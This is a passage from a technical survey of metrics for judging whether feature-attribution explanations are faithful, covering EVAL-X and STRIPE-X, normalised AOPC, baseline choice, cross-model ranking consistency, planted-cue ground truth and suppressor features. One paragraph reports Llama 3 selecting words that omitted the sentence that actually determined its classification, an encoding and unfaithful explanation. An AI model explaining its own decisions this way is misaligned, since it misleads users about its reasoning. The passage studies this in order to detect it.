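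EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues developed to detect encoding, uses a separate evaluator network. During training, each input feature has a 50% chance of being masked, regardless of the input's content, so the evaluator cannot learn a code from the masks. It then receives only the features that the explanation selected, and the score is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. In the example, the evaluator receives *a* but treats its selection as random, so it gives the matching label a probability of 0.7. The match actually occurs 90% of the time, so the score is 0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3 ≈ −0.44.

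Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. In the table, the explanation that includes *c* scores highest. But if an explanation may show only one feature, the encoding explanation scores higher than both non-encoding ones. Such limits are common because people want short explanations.

STRIPE-X subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score:

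$$\text{STRIPE-X}=\text{EVAL-X}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[I(E_v;\,y\mid x_v=a)\right].$$

The mutual information *I* measures how much the selection reveals about the label beyond the selected values. It is zero for the three non-encoding explanations and about 0.10 for the encoding one. Puli and colleagues set the weight α to 20, which gives the encoding explanation a score of −0.44 − 20 × 0.10 ≈ −2.48. They prove that for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, a large enough α gives the encoding explanation the lower score. In this example, a non-encoding explanation cannot score below −0.69, the score for guessing at random, so any lower score shows that an explanation is encoding.

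It is debatable whether every honest explanation should rank above every encoding one. A doctor who can see only one item may learn more from an explanation that shows the relevant scan than from one that always shows the same scan. STRIPE-X penalizes explanations that hide the reason for their choice, which is a different aim from showing the most useful feature. Trained networks estimate both terms of the score, and their errors can make an honest explanation look like an encoding one, especially when the penalty has a large weight.

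#### Tests of the remedies

Hsia and colleagues showed that an encoding explanation can come close to the best EVAL-X score. Their explainer takes the classifier's prediction for a film review and selects the ten words most typical of that class in the training data, without checking how the classifier used them. The evaluator still identified the correct label for 83.7% of reviews, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on full reviews. With 100 words, the evaluator reached 92.4%.

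Jethani and colleagues also built REAL-X, an explainer that trains its predictor on random masks before training its selector, so that the two cannot learn a shared code. Puli and colleagues found that REAL-X still encoded when it could select only one feature. In a task where the colour of an image determined which of two animal pictures set the label, REAL-X always selected the relevant animal and never the colour.

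A newer test gives a better result when the number of features is flexible. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) used synthetic data in which the sign of one feature, the switch, decides which other features determine the label. An accurate explanation should always include the switch. REAL-X always did, but INVASE, which trains its selector and predictor together, included it only about 51% of the time, and L2X about 58%. INVASE and L2X replace missing features with zero, so the predictor can treat a zero in the switch's place as a code for one of the switch's two signs. Ellinson and colleagues prove that this code lets the explainer omit the switch half the time without losing accuracy, and INVASE omitted it about 49% of the time.

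The researchers' own method, Hide&Seek, replaces missing features with random values drawn from the data, so that the predictor cannot easily tell which values are real. Although it trains both networks together, it found the switch in 100% of cases in the median run. With correlated features, the average stayed above 99.4%. In theory, leakage is impossible only if the random values also fit the remaining features, but Hide&Seek draws each value separately for simplicity. A predictor could in principle learn to spot unlikely combinations, but the researchers saw no sign of this.

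Encoding can also occur in explanations that a language model writes. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, a model from 2024, to classify short reviews and select every word it had based its answer on. Each review described the writer's day with one adjective and a film with another. A final sentence either confirmed the adjectives or told the reader to swap them. In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the final sentence, which determined whether the adjectives were swapped. Its explanations had a STRIPE-X score of −2.78, far below the −0.69 for random guessing.

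## Does the winner stay the same when the metric or its settings change?

Developers often choose the explanation method that won a published comparison. That choice is safe only if the method would also have won with another reasonable metric, another replacement value or another model. Researchers have doubted since at least 2019 that winners are this consistent.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, used a test from psychology to check whether a metric ranks explanation methods in the same order on different images. They compared four attribution methods for a small image classifier and an edge detector that ignores the classifier. The metrics were AOPC and the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the effect of replacing that pixel alone. Scores depended on how the metrics were implemented, and the metrics did not seem to measure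 the same property. The rankings were also inconsistent across images, so the method with the best average score may be a poor choice for a particular image.

Researchers working on text models found similar disagreements. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposed grading metrics by their diagnosticity, the probability that a metric scores the more faithful of two explanations higher. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) introduced "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which hide words at random with probabilities that depend on their attributions. The soft versions had higher diagnosticity than the ordinary ones in 16 of 18 cases, but they averaged only 0.529 and 0.462, against 0.394 and 0.349 for the ordinary versions. Choosing at random would give 0.5 if there were no ties.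 The metrics also ranked different attribution methods best.

Some of these disagreements come from measurement faults that researchers can fix, such as scoring two methods under unequal conditions. Others would remain even then because the metrics test different claims about the model. Shanklin and colleagues consider this the main source of disagreement.

### Scores with different ranges

The clearest fault affects comparisons between models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that the best and worst possible AOPC depend on how a model combines its features. They use four small models, each with four features that are all present and an output of 1. The table gives the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal can reach. (Their average leaves out the zero drop before the first removal.)

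| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Adds 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Adds 0.7 if either of two features is present, and 0.3 if either of the others is | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| Adds 0.7 if both of two features are present, and 0.3 if both of the others are | 0.65 | 0.925 |

For the first model, the exact attribution gives drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, which average 0.75. For the second model, a ranking that wrongly puts the 0.2 feature ahead of the 0.7 feature gives drops of 0.2, 0.9, 1 and 1, which average 0.775. The wrong ranking scores higher than the exact attribution because the second model relies on fewer features.

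The highest possible AOPC differs just as much between real models. On short restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, it was about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. A score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first model but poor for the second.

The repair is to express each score as a position between the two limits for the same model and input:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC}=\frac{\mathrm{AOPC}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}} .$$

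Both perfect rankings now score 1, and the wrong ranking for the second model scores 0.77. For texts of up to 12 words, Edin and colleagues found the highest and lowest possible scores by trying every order. For longer texts, they ran a beam search like Zhou and Shah's once for each limit. A beam of five was enough on most datasets, but news articles needed a beam of 1,000. A text of 512 tokens (words or word pieces) took about ten minutes with a beam of five.

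They applied this to twelve language models and eight attribution methods. The table shows the Kendall rank correlation between the orders before and after normalisation, where 1 means the order did not change.

| Dataset | Order of models, comprehensiveness | Order of models, sufficiency | Order of methods, comprehensiveness | Order of methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
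| Film review sentences (SST-2) | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| News (AG-News) | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the order of methods within a model. This is partly because every method's score for a single input goes through the same formula, which keeps the methods in the same order. Their order can change only when the scores are averaged over many inputs with different limits.

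Edin and colleagues list eleven published studies that compare AOPC across models, including the one by Hase and colleagues. Several of these studies claim that a new architecture or training method makes models easier to explain. Those conclusions are in doubt, but Edin and colleagues did not rerun any of the studies, so nobody has shown the conclusions to be wrong. Some differences between models also remain after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model. A normalised score of 1 shows only that no other order of the inputs would score higher, because the upper limit is the best score on the same metric.

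### Unequal amounts of text

The soft metrics have a different fault, which affects comparisons between methods for the same model. The soft sufficiency test keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution and otherwise blanks it. It then measures how far the model's next-word probabilities move, relative to how far they move when the whole input is blank. A higher score is better, and 1 means the probabilities did not change.

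An attribution with larger values keeps more words, however it ranks them. Suppose one attribution gives the words of the four-word review values of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Both rank the words in the same order, but the first keeps 1.5 words on average and the second keeps three. The second will usually get the better sufficiency score because the model receives more of the review.

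*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports this effect in explanations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. Huang and Chan correct for it by raising every attribution value to a power α, chosen separately for each method and input so that the average value equals a target such as 0.375. For the second attribution above, α is about 3.8, which changes its values to 0.67, 0.43, 0.26 and 0.14. The order stays the same, and both attributions now keep 1.5 words on average. They repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

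The table shows the effect on film reviews. The two sufficiency columns use different scales, so only the order within each column matters. Value Zeroing blanks one word's internal representation at a time. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention.

| Attribution | Average words kept before repair | Soft sufficiency before repair | Soft sufficiency after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
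| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random values | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

The repair swapped the positions of random values and Value Zeroing, moving random values from second to last and Value Zeroing from last to second. A metric that ranks random values above every established method is faulty, and matching the amount of text removes most of this problem for sufficiency.

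The repair did not produce a stable winner. Averaged over five datasets, DeepLIFT, a relative of the gradient methods, was narrowly best on sufficiency for Llama, while two simple gradient methods tied for first on Mistral 7B, another small model. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness for both models, but its lead for Llama depended on one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where scores ran from about 1.6 to 2.4, compared with less than 0.82 on the other four datasets. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM drops from first to fourth of nine for Llama, and Value Zeroing rises from eighth to first. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM combines to get the best score on each dataset, but ran most of the competing methods with default settings.

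Random values still did about as well as several real methods on comprehensiveness. For Llama they averaged 0.779, slightly above attention (0.768) and Value Zeroing (0.766). The repair makes the comparison fairer, but the test may not separate good attributions from bad ones.

The winner can also depend on whether the test lets the model's attention change, and neither version of the test is faulty. When words are removed, a language model shifts its attention to the remaining words. Huang and Chan repeated the tests with attention fixed at its values for the full text, so that only the content of the missing words could affect the output. For Llama, Value Zeroing then had the best average comprehensiveness and Grad-ELLM came seventh. The ordinary test measures the full effect of removing a word, including any shift of attention to other words, while the fixed-attention version measures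 what the word contributed under the model's original attention.

### Effects that cancel out

Tests that remove many features together can also hide important ones. Suppose four measurements in a patient's record change the predicted risk of death by +0.3, −0.3, +0.1 and +0.1. A ranking by size of effect puts the first two on top, but removing them together leaves the predicted risk unchanged because their effects cancel. Removing the last two changes it by 0.2, so a worse ranking that puts them on top gets a better score.

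Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, argue that this has distorted comparisons of explanations for time series. Their alternative, the cumulative prediction difference (CPD), removes the top *K* points one at a time and adds up the size of every change:

$$\mathrm{CPD}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left\lVert F(x^{(k)})-F(x^{(k+1)})\right\rVert_1 .$$

Here *F* gives the probabilities of all classes, and the double bars mean the sum of their absolute changes. If we count only the predicted risk, the better ranking in the example now gets 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and the worse one gets 0.2.

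They tested this on a model that predicts in-hospital deaths from intensive-care records. The table compares comprehensiveness, with the top 20% of points removed together, and CPD for the top 50 points. Higher is better for both. Extrmask and ContraLSP are recent methods that, like Dynamask, learn a mask.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | CPD |
|---|---|---|
| Extrmask | 0.234 | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 0.127 | 0.013 |
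| Dynamask | 0.016 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.001 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 0.004 | 0.366 |

Integrated gradients, a 2017 method, looks useless on comprehensiveness but beats all the mask methods on CPD. TIMING, the researchers' own refinement of it, keeps random stretches of the series intact while computing the gradients. Its lead over plain integrated gradients is small here and on most of the other datasets, though its CPD was twice as high on one set of boiler measurements. The tests behind the two columns also removed different numbers of points, so cancellation may not explain the whole reversal.

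A cleaner comparison ranks the same integrated gradients by signed value and by absolute value. After the top 10% of points were removed, the model kept its original prediction for 85.5% of patients with the signed ranking and 97.4% with the absolute one, so the signed ranking looks much better. But the absolute ranking scores better on CPD, 0.342 to 0.248. The signed ranking puts the points that support the prediction first, so their effects add up, whereas the absolute ranking mixes them with points that oppose it.

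Cancellation is therefore a fault if the ranking is meant to list the points with the most influence in either direction. A doctor might want that list, or might instead want a list of the evidence for the prediction. For the second list, removing the points together is reasonable and the signed version should win.

CPD also has a weakness, because it counts every movement of the output, including any erratic movement caused by strange inputs. Jang and colleagues warn that a method could inflate its score by alternating points that raise the output with points that lower it, and ask users not to order points by sign.

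Ranking by CPD also gives a different winner from ranking by AUP or AUR. On synthetic data in which the important measurements switch over time, Extrmask had the best AUP (0.978), ContraLSP the best AUR (0.851) and TIMING the best CPD (0.208). The same method can also score very differently on the same metric in two papers. Dynamask's AUP on the "state" data was 0.88 in Crabbé and van der Schaar's paper but only 0.335 in Jang and colleagues' comparison, where LIME reached 0.944. Differences in the data, the trained model or the scoring code could contribute to this gap.

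### Changing the replacement value

The choice of replacement value can change the winner even when all methods face identical conditions. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove this for the simplest possible model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i+b .$$

In a linear model, replacing feature *i* with zero lowers the output by *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, so the best deletion order sorts the features by weight times value. Integrated gradients, occlusion, RISE and the gradient multiplied by the input all produce this order. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the feature, the output changes by *w*ᵢ/2 on average, whatever the feature's value.

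Suppose a linear model has one feature with weight 1 and value 3, and another with weight 2 and value 1. Replacing each feature with zero lowers the output by 3 and 2, respectively, so the first feature matters more. Adding the same amount of noise to each changes the output by 0.5 and 1 on average, so the second matters more. Both results are correct. The replacement test measures how much each feature contributes compared with a value of zero, while the noise test measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each.

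Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient, which ranks features by weight alone, has the best deletion score under this noise, but they have the sign wrong. Adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so the reverse order would have the lowest (best) deletion area. The gradient's order wins if the noise is subtracted. Their main conclusion still holds, because the order that wins with a zero baseline need not win with noise, whether the noise is added or subtracted.

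They then tested more than 15 attribution methods on the image classifier ResNet50 with over 2,000 photographs. The replacement values included noise, single colours, local averages, shuffled pixels and images that keep only some of the original frequencies. The order of the methods on the deletion test changed greatly with the replacement value, both for ResNet50 and for a vision transformer. A researcher could therefore favour a particular method by choosing a replacement value that suits it.

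#### Why insertion looks more stable

On the insertion test, the order of methods for ResNet50 changed much less across 11 replacement values. This stability is less reassuring than it looks because, on average, about 80% of the insertion score came from altered images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images close to it. Picard and colleagues measured this as each altered image's distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal features.

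The insertion test starts from an image made only of replacement values, so methods score well if they quickly turn this strange image into something the network recognises. Picard and colleagues think this is why the replacement value makes little difference. Each method may keep its rank because it has the same advantage or disadvantage with every replacement value, rather than because the ranking is right.

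Picard and colleagues scored 12 methods by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area and found that their order still changed across ten replacement values. Earlier researchers had proposed this difference, which TRACE and Ra-NEM also use, as a score that depends less on the replacement value. Picard and colleagues suggest that the earlier work had tested only replacement values that remove little information. Ra-NEM did keep its lead in a smaller test with three replacement values.

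#### A replacement value for each model

Picard and colleagues propose that a good replacement value should remove information without making the image too unusual for the network. None of the existing values they tested did both. The network confidently assigned a class to most images that consisted only of replacement values, even though grey or black areas look empty to people.

Filling the gap with a realistic image generator can also penalise a correct ranking. Suppose a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A correct ranking puts the snow first, but when the test removes the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow. The classifier's output hardly changes, so the ranking gets a poor score.

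To solve this, they create a separate replacement image for each network. An optimiser adjusts the image until the numbers entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible, so that the layer's output depends only on its biases, the fixed values it adds. To keep the image from looking too unnatural, the optimiser holds the strength of each spatial frequency at its average in the training photographs and changes only how the frequencies line up.

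This image removed information while making inputs less strange than the existing replacement values did. But Picard and colleagues do not show that using it identifies the most faithful attribution method. Even if the whole image carries no information for the network, parts of it could when the test combines them with parts of a photograph. The linear example also shows that even a perfect replacement image would represent only one meaning of "removed".

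### Changing the model or the data

Published comparisons often use one or two models and a single dataset. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues) tests how far such results carry over by running eight attribution methods on 26 combinations of image network, dataset and test. It uses six networks and four datasets, covering satellite images, food, everyday objects and places. The two tests remove either the most or the least important pixels first and measure how far the network's accuracy falls.

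They then compared how the eight methods ranked in pairs of combinations that differed in only one respect. They called a rank correlation above 0.8 strong.

| What changed | Pairs compared | Pairs with a strong correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Most or least important pixels first | 9 | 0 |

For example, guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, did very well on one network trained on everyday objects but ranked third from last on the same type of network trained on food. Replacing the removed pixels with ROAD's noisy estimates did not help. In four combinations chosen at random, no pair was strongly correlated.

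The order of methods may change because a method really does describe one network better than another, for instance when its simplifying assumptions fit that network. These experiments had no independent answer to check against, so they cannot separate real differences in faithfulness from errors in the test. In the last row of the table, the network, images and attributions are the same and only the order of removal differs, so the low correlations must come from the tests. Removing the least important pixels first is the insertion test in reverse, so the results differ at least partly because the tests measure different things. With only eight methods, a few near-ties can also push a correlation below 0.8.

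Duan and colleagues combine all 26 results into one leaderboard, Meta-Rank. For each pair of methods, they calculate how often one beats the other and convert this share *p* into log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). They then give each method a score so that the differences between scores match the log-odds. The gradient multiplied by the input came first with 2.32, integrated gradients came second with 2.07, and an older method called deconvolution came last with −3.97.

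The difference of 0.25 between the top two methods corresponds to the first beating the second in about 56% of combinations, little better than chance. The difference of 3.0 between the bottom two corresponds to the higher-ranked method winning in about 95%. The leaderboard is therefore good evidence against deconvolution, but weak evidence about which of the leading methods to use on a particular network.

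### Rankings that hold

Some changes make little difference to how explanation methods rank. Duan and colleagues compared methods on several versions of a network saved during training and found that the ranking after 100 and 150 passes through the data was almost the same as after 200. A developer who continues training a nearly converged model may not need to repeat the comparison, although this result does not cover retraining from scratch.

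Different metrics can also agree within a fixed set-up. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attribution methods with 17 metrics on models that read documents such as forms and receipts. The tests covered four models, eight datasets and three tasks: classifying documents, labelling the words in them and answering questions about them. AOPC, sufficiency, the area between two perturbation curves and two metrics based on correlation gave similar rankings of the methods. Occlusion came first on average for faithfulness, followed by attention, then a method that removes one group of features at a time, then integrated gradients. Simple gradient methods were near the bottom on most metrics.

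Saifullah and colleagues also tested which differences were statistically significant, which many comparisons leave out. On several metrics, methods ranked far apart did not differ significantly. Two metrics were uninformative. Monotonicity is 1 only if the output changes steadily in one direction, so small fluctuations made it 0 almost every time. Infidelity gave nearly the same score to every method except the two based on attention.

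The agreement among the other metrics is encouraging, but it may partly reflect choices they had in common. All the metrics that replace features used the same replacement values and grouped words and image patches in the same way. Occlusion used these values too, which gave it an advantage on tests that measure the effect of the same replacements. Saifullah and colleagues chose the values that reduced each model's accuracy least when features were replaced at random, assuming that a larger drop comes from unfamiliar inputs. Picard and colleagues' results suggest that a replacement value with little effect may instead have removed less information.

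The two large comparisons also disagree about particular methods. The gradient multiplied by the input ranked first on Duan and colleagues' leaderboard for images but was among the weakest methods for documents, while integrated gradients did well in both. Someone choosing a method for a new model would therefore do better to compare methods on that model, using several replacement values and a significance test. This may not reveal a single winner, but it can identify methods that do badly under every setting.

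## Do tests with known answers settle the matter?

When two metrics that query a model disagree, nothing outside the model shows which one is right. AUP, AUR and AUPRC avoid this problem by comparing an attribution with a list of the truly important features, but their reliability depends on the accuracy of that list. Researchers get the list by writing the model by hand, generating the data from a known rule, or altering real data so that a planted cue is the only useful signal.

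Whoever writes a model by hand knows which features it uses, so the correct answer needs little further argument. But hand-written models are far simpler than the networks people want explained, so a method can do well on them and still fail on a network. They can also be too easy, as Crabbé and van der Schaar's function was when methods were scored by AUP.

With generated data, the designer knows which features set the label, but the network learns its own way of predicting it. Near-perfect accuracy shows that the network used enough features to predict the label, but it may not have used all of them. Accuracy is still the usual argument for assuming that the network relies on the designer's features. Suppose a series is positive if it contains a raised stretch of 60 time steps. A network could respond to the first raised step and ignore the other 59. An attribution that correctly highlighted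 only that step would have perfect precision but a recall of 1/60 when scored against all 60 steps.

Real photographs and texts already contain signals that predict the label, so a network may use those signals and ignore the planted cue.

### Forcing a model to use a planted cue

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a way to rule this out. They keep each image's label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise. At *r* = 0.5 the new labels are random, so nothing in the original image predicts them. They then add a cue, such as a watermark, only to images whose new label is positive. A network that ignores the cue can have an average accuracy of at most max(*r*, 1 − *r*), which is 50% here. A network with 95% accuracy on new images must therefore be using the cue.

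Earlier tests lacked this guarantee. In one, Adebayo and colleagues placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that always matched the label, and counted the background as the right answer. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on those images and found that it was accurate whether it saw the animal alone, the background alone, or both, so it was unclear which of the two a correct attribution should highlight.

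A network can also use the absence of a cue. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, the network may use only the top edge and classify an image as negative when there is no watermark there. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution as correct anywhere that any version of the cue could appear.

They trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, using five kinds of cue: blur, noise, a watermark, and changes of brightness or hue. About 70 of the networks were more than 95% accurate. For these, nearly all of the attribution should have fallen inside the altered region. SHAP did best, placing 69% of its attribution there on average, but the region covered an average of 40% of the image, so an attribution spread evenly would have scored 40%. The methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence.

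Attention did worse in a test on beer reviews. Zhou and colleagues gave the reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network was over 97% accurate, yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention. The average over 11 training runs was 10.3%. This may be because the network mixes each word's representation with those of its neighbours before it applies attention, so attention to "beer" could pass on information from "the" in front of it. Someone reading the attention weights would then miss the articles even though the network was using them.

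Zhou and Shah later used the same random relabelling to test their beam search. One limit of the guarantee is that it requires the original features to be useless. If they are useful, the right answer is a range instead of a single value. Zhou and colleagues calculate this range by using the Shapley value to divide the accuracy between the cue and the original features. For a network with perfect accuracy, the cue's share is at least 1.5 − *r*, where *r* is the fraction of labels left unchanged. If 80% of the labels are unchanged, any share from 70% to 100% is acceptable.

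The guarantee also covers only the cue as a whole. A network may recognise a watermark from a single letter, and an accurate attribution would then leave out the other letters. Planted cues are therefore better suited to testing precision than recall. A high AUP requires the highlighted pixels to lie inside the cue's region, which the guarantee supports, but a high AUR requires high values across the whole region, even if the network uses only part of it.

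### When the listed answer is wrong

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) described similar problems with generated data in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. They studied graph neural networks, which read sets of nodes joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A common test at the time planted small patterns, called motifs, in artificial graphs and marked an explanation as correct if it highlighted the motif. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the ways in which they found that this can go wrong:

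- A network may never use the motif. If one class contains motif A and the other contains motif B, the network can learn to recognise only B and predict A's class by default. An accurate explanation would then not highlight A.
- The graph may contain more evidence than the network needs, so an accurate explanation can leave some of it out.
- A trivial rule, such as highlighting a node's nearest neighbours, may find the motif without consulting the network at all.
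- The network may predict poorly, or its design may force it to process other parts of the graph. A low score is then the network's fault and not the explanation's.

Even a motif that the network uses may be larger than necessary. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) examined the "house", a popular motif made of a square with a triangle on top. For several types of node, the square or the triangle alone predicted the label almost as well as the whole house. An explanation that included only the triangle could therefore be complete and still score lower on recall.

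These criticisms date from 2021, and researchers have since designed tests to address them. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) introduced a data generator meant to avoid redundant evidence, weak networks and trivial answers. But a generator cannot control what each network learns, so researchers still need to check each network. If they know the cue in advance, they can compare the network's outputs on pairs of inputs with and without it. This check also avoids the out-of-distribution problem if the training data contained both kinds of input. It shows whether the network responds to the cue, but not which part of the cue it responds to.

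### Features that only cancel noise

Sometimes nobody has made a mistake and the right list is still unclear. Suppose one microphone records a voice *y* plus the hum *d* of a machine, and another records only the hum:

$$x_1=y+d,\qquad x_2=d .$$

The voice and the hum are independent. A linear model can recover the voice perfectly by subtracting one recording from the other, with weights of 1 and −1:

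$$f(x)=1\cdot x_1+(-1)\cdot x_2=y .$$

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the same example without the microphones. The second recording contains no information about the voice, but the model needs it to remove the hum from the first. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

If the voice is 1 and the hum is 3, the inputs are 4 and 3 and the output is 1. Replacing *x*₁ with zero changes the output by 4, and replacing *x*₂ with zero changes it by 3. Rescaling these changes so that the larger is 1 gives an attribution of 1 and 0.75. The attribution's AUP is a perfect 1 if the list of important features contains both recordings, but only 0.625 if the list contains just the recording with the voice.

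The first list contains the inputs that the function depends on, and the second contains the inputs that carry information about the label. Even "the output depends on *x*₂" has two meanings. The output changes if someone edits the second recording alone, as a deletion test does, but it stays the same if the machine gets louder, which changes both recordings.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) make suppressors the centre of their case in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. They give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may need age to interpret the reading. They also show that a suppressor can have a larger weight than the informative feature. In their two-feature classification problem, only the first feature carries information, but the noise in the two features is correlated. The best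 linear model has weights in the ratio

$$w_1:w_2=1:-\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2},$$

where *c* is the correlation and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the noise. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are 0.70 for the informative feature and −0.71 for the suppressor.

Gradients, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all give suppressors non-zero importance. Deletion tests do not correct this. Haufe and colleagues point out that removing the suppressor always makes the model less accurate in both of their examples, so a method that highlights it appears faithful.

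It is uncertain how often this matters in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says the effect is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields. A high attribution on an uninformative feature also doesn't prove that the model uses it as a suppressor. *Feature salience* (2026) tested images with planted watermarks and changes in lightness, and found that attributions mainly followed whatever stood out visually. According to Haufe and colleagues, this happened even for features absent from the training data.

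Suppressors also weaken the guarantee for planted cues. If a cue brightens one patch of a photograph, a network may compare the patch with its surroundings to decide whether it has been altered. The surroundings by themselves contain no information about the label, so Zhou and colleagues would count any attribution there as an error, even though the network may be using them.

### Comparing known answers with deletion scores

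If known-answer tests and deletion tests both measured faithfulness well, they should mostly agree on the same explanations. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) checked this with artificial time series in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* Each series has 150 time steps of random noise, with a level shift, pulse, sine wave or trend added at a random position. Each type of pattern appears in two datasets. In one, the pattern is twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0. In the other, it lasts 60 steps in class 1 and 30 in class 0.

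Baer and colleagues trained two networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on each of the eight datasets and explained 300 predictions per network with gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. They scored every explanation in two ways:

- The known-answer score is AUPRC, with every step of the pattern counted as important. They rescaled it so that a random ranking gets about 0 and a perfect one gets 1.
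- The deletion score is the average gap between the least-important-first and most-important-first deletion curves, and higher is better. The replacement value was either zero or random noise.

Averaged over networks and methods, the known-answer score was higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while the deletion score was higher for class 0 in six. Individual explanations that did well on one score did not reliably do well on the other. The average rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 across datasets and classes.

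These averages hide a large difference between the two networks. The table shows some of the results for occlusion, with zero as the replacement value.

| Network and pattern | Known answer, class 0 | Known answer, class 1 | Deletion, class 0 | Deletion, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, sine wave, stronger in class 1 | 0.308 | 0.681 | 0.561 | 0.231 |
| InceptionTime, sine wave, stronger in class 1 | 0.219 | 0.681 | 0.417 | 0.428 |
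| InceptionTime, pulse, longer in class 1 | 0.226 | 0.555 | 0.105 | 0.540 |

For ResNet, the two scores favour opposite classes. For InceptionTime, the deletion score barely separates the classes on the sine wave and agrees with the known answer on the pulse. The two scores can therefore conflict, but whether they do depends on the network as well as the metrics.

Baer and colleagues conclude that attribution methods really perform better on one class than the other. That follows only if the networks use the whole pattern in both classes. A network might look for a strong wave and predict class 0 whenever it finds none, the default-class problem Faber and colleagues described. A low known-answer score for class 0 would then be a fault in the list, although this would not explain ResNet's high deletion scores for the same class. Baer and colleagues raise a similar doubt about level shifts,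 where a network may respond only to the points where the level changes. Their results show that a deletion score is a poor substitute for a known-answer score on these data, but they don't show which score describes the networks better.

An older paper, *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022), found much closer agreement. It tested a score that combines necessity and sufficiency, the graph counterparts of comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text. On three graph datasets, this score correlated strongly with known-answer scores across explanation methods. This is an easier test than Baer and colleagues' comparison of individual explanations, because a method's average score can be reliable even if its score on any one input is not. Two of the datasets also rely on the kind of planted motifs that Faber and colleagues criticised.

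### Tuning attributions on known models

Known answers could also help to design an attribution method. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) takes a first step by starting from simple models that return 1 inside a box of input values and 0 outside it. Choosing the attributions for these models determines them for every continuous model, provided that the attribution of a sum of models is the sum of their attributions and that nearly identical models get nearly identical attributions. The attribution for each feature is then a weighted average of the model's outputs over all possible inputs, though some weights may be negative. Choosing an attribution method means choosing these weights for each feature.

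This turns the design of a method into an optimisation problem. Taimeskhanov and Garreau study linear models, where the coefficients *w* give the known answer. A feature is important if its coefficient is larger than a threshold β in absolute value, and the method finds it if its attribution is at least α in absolute value. If the weights for each feature are non-negative and add up to 1, the attribution for feature *j* is *w*·*m*⁽ʲ⁾, where *m*⁽ʲ⁾ is the average input under those weights. Recall is perfect when

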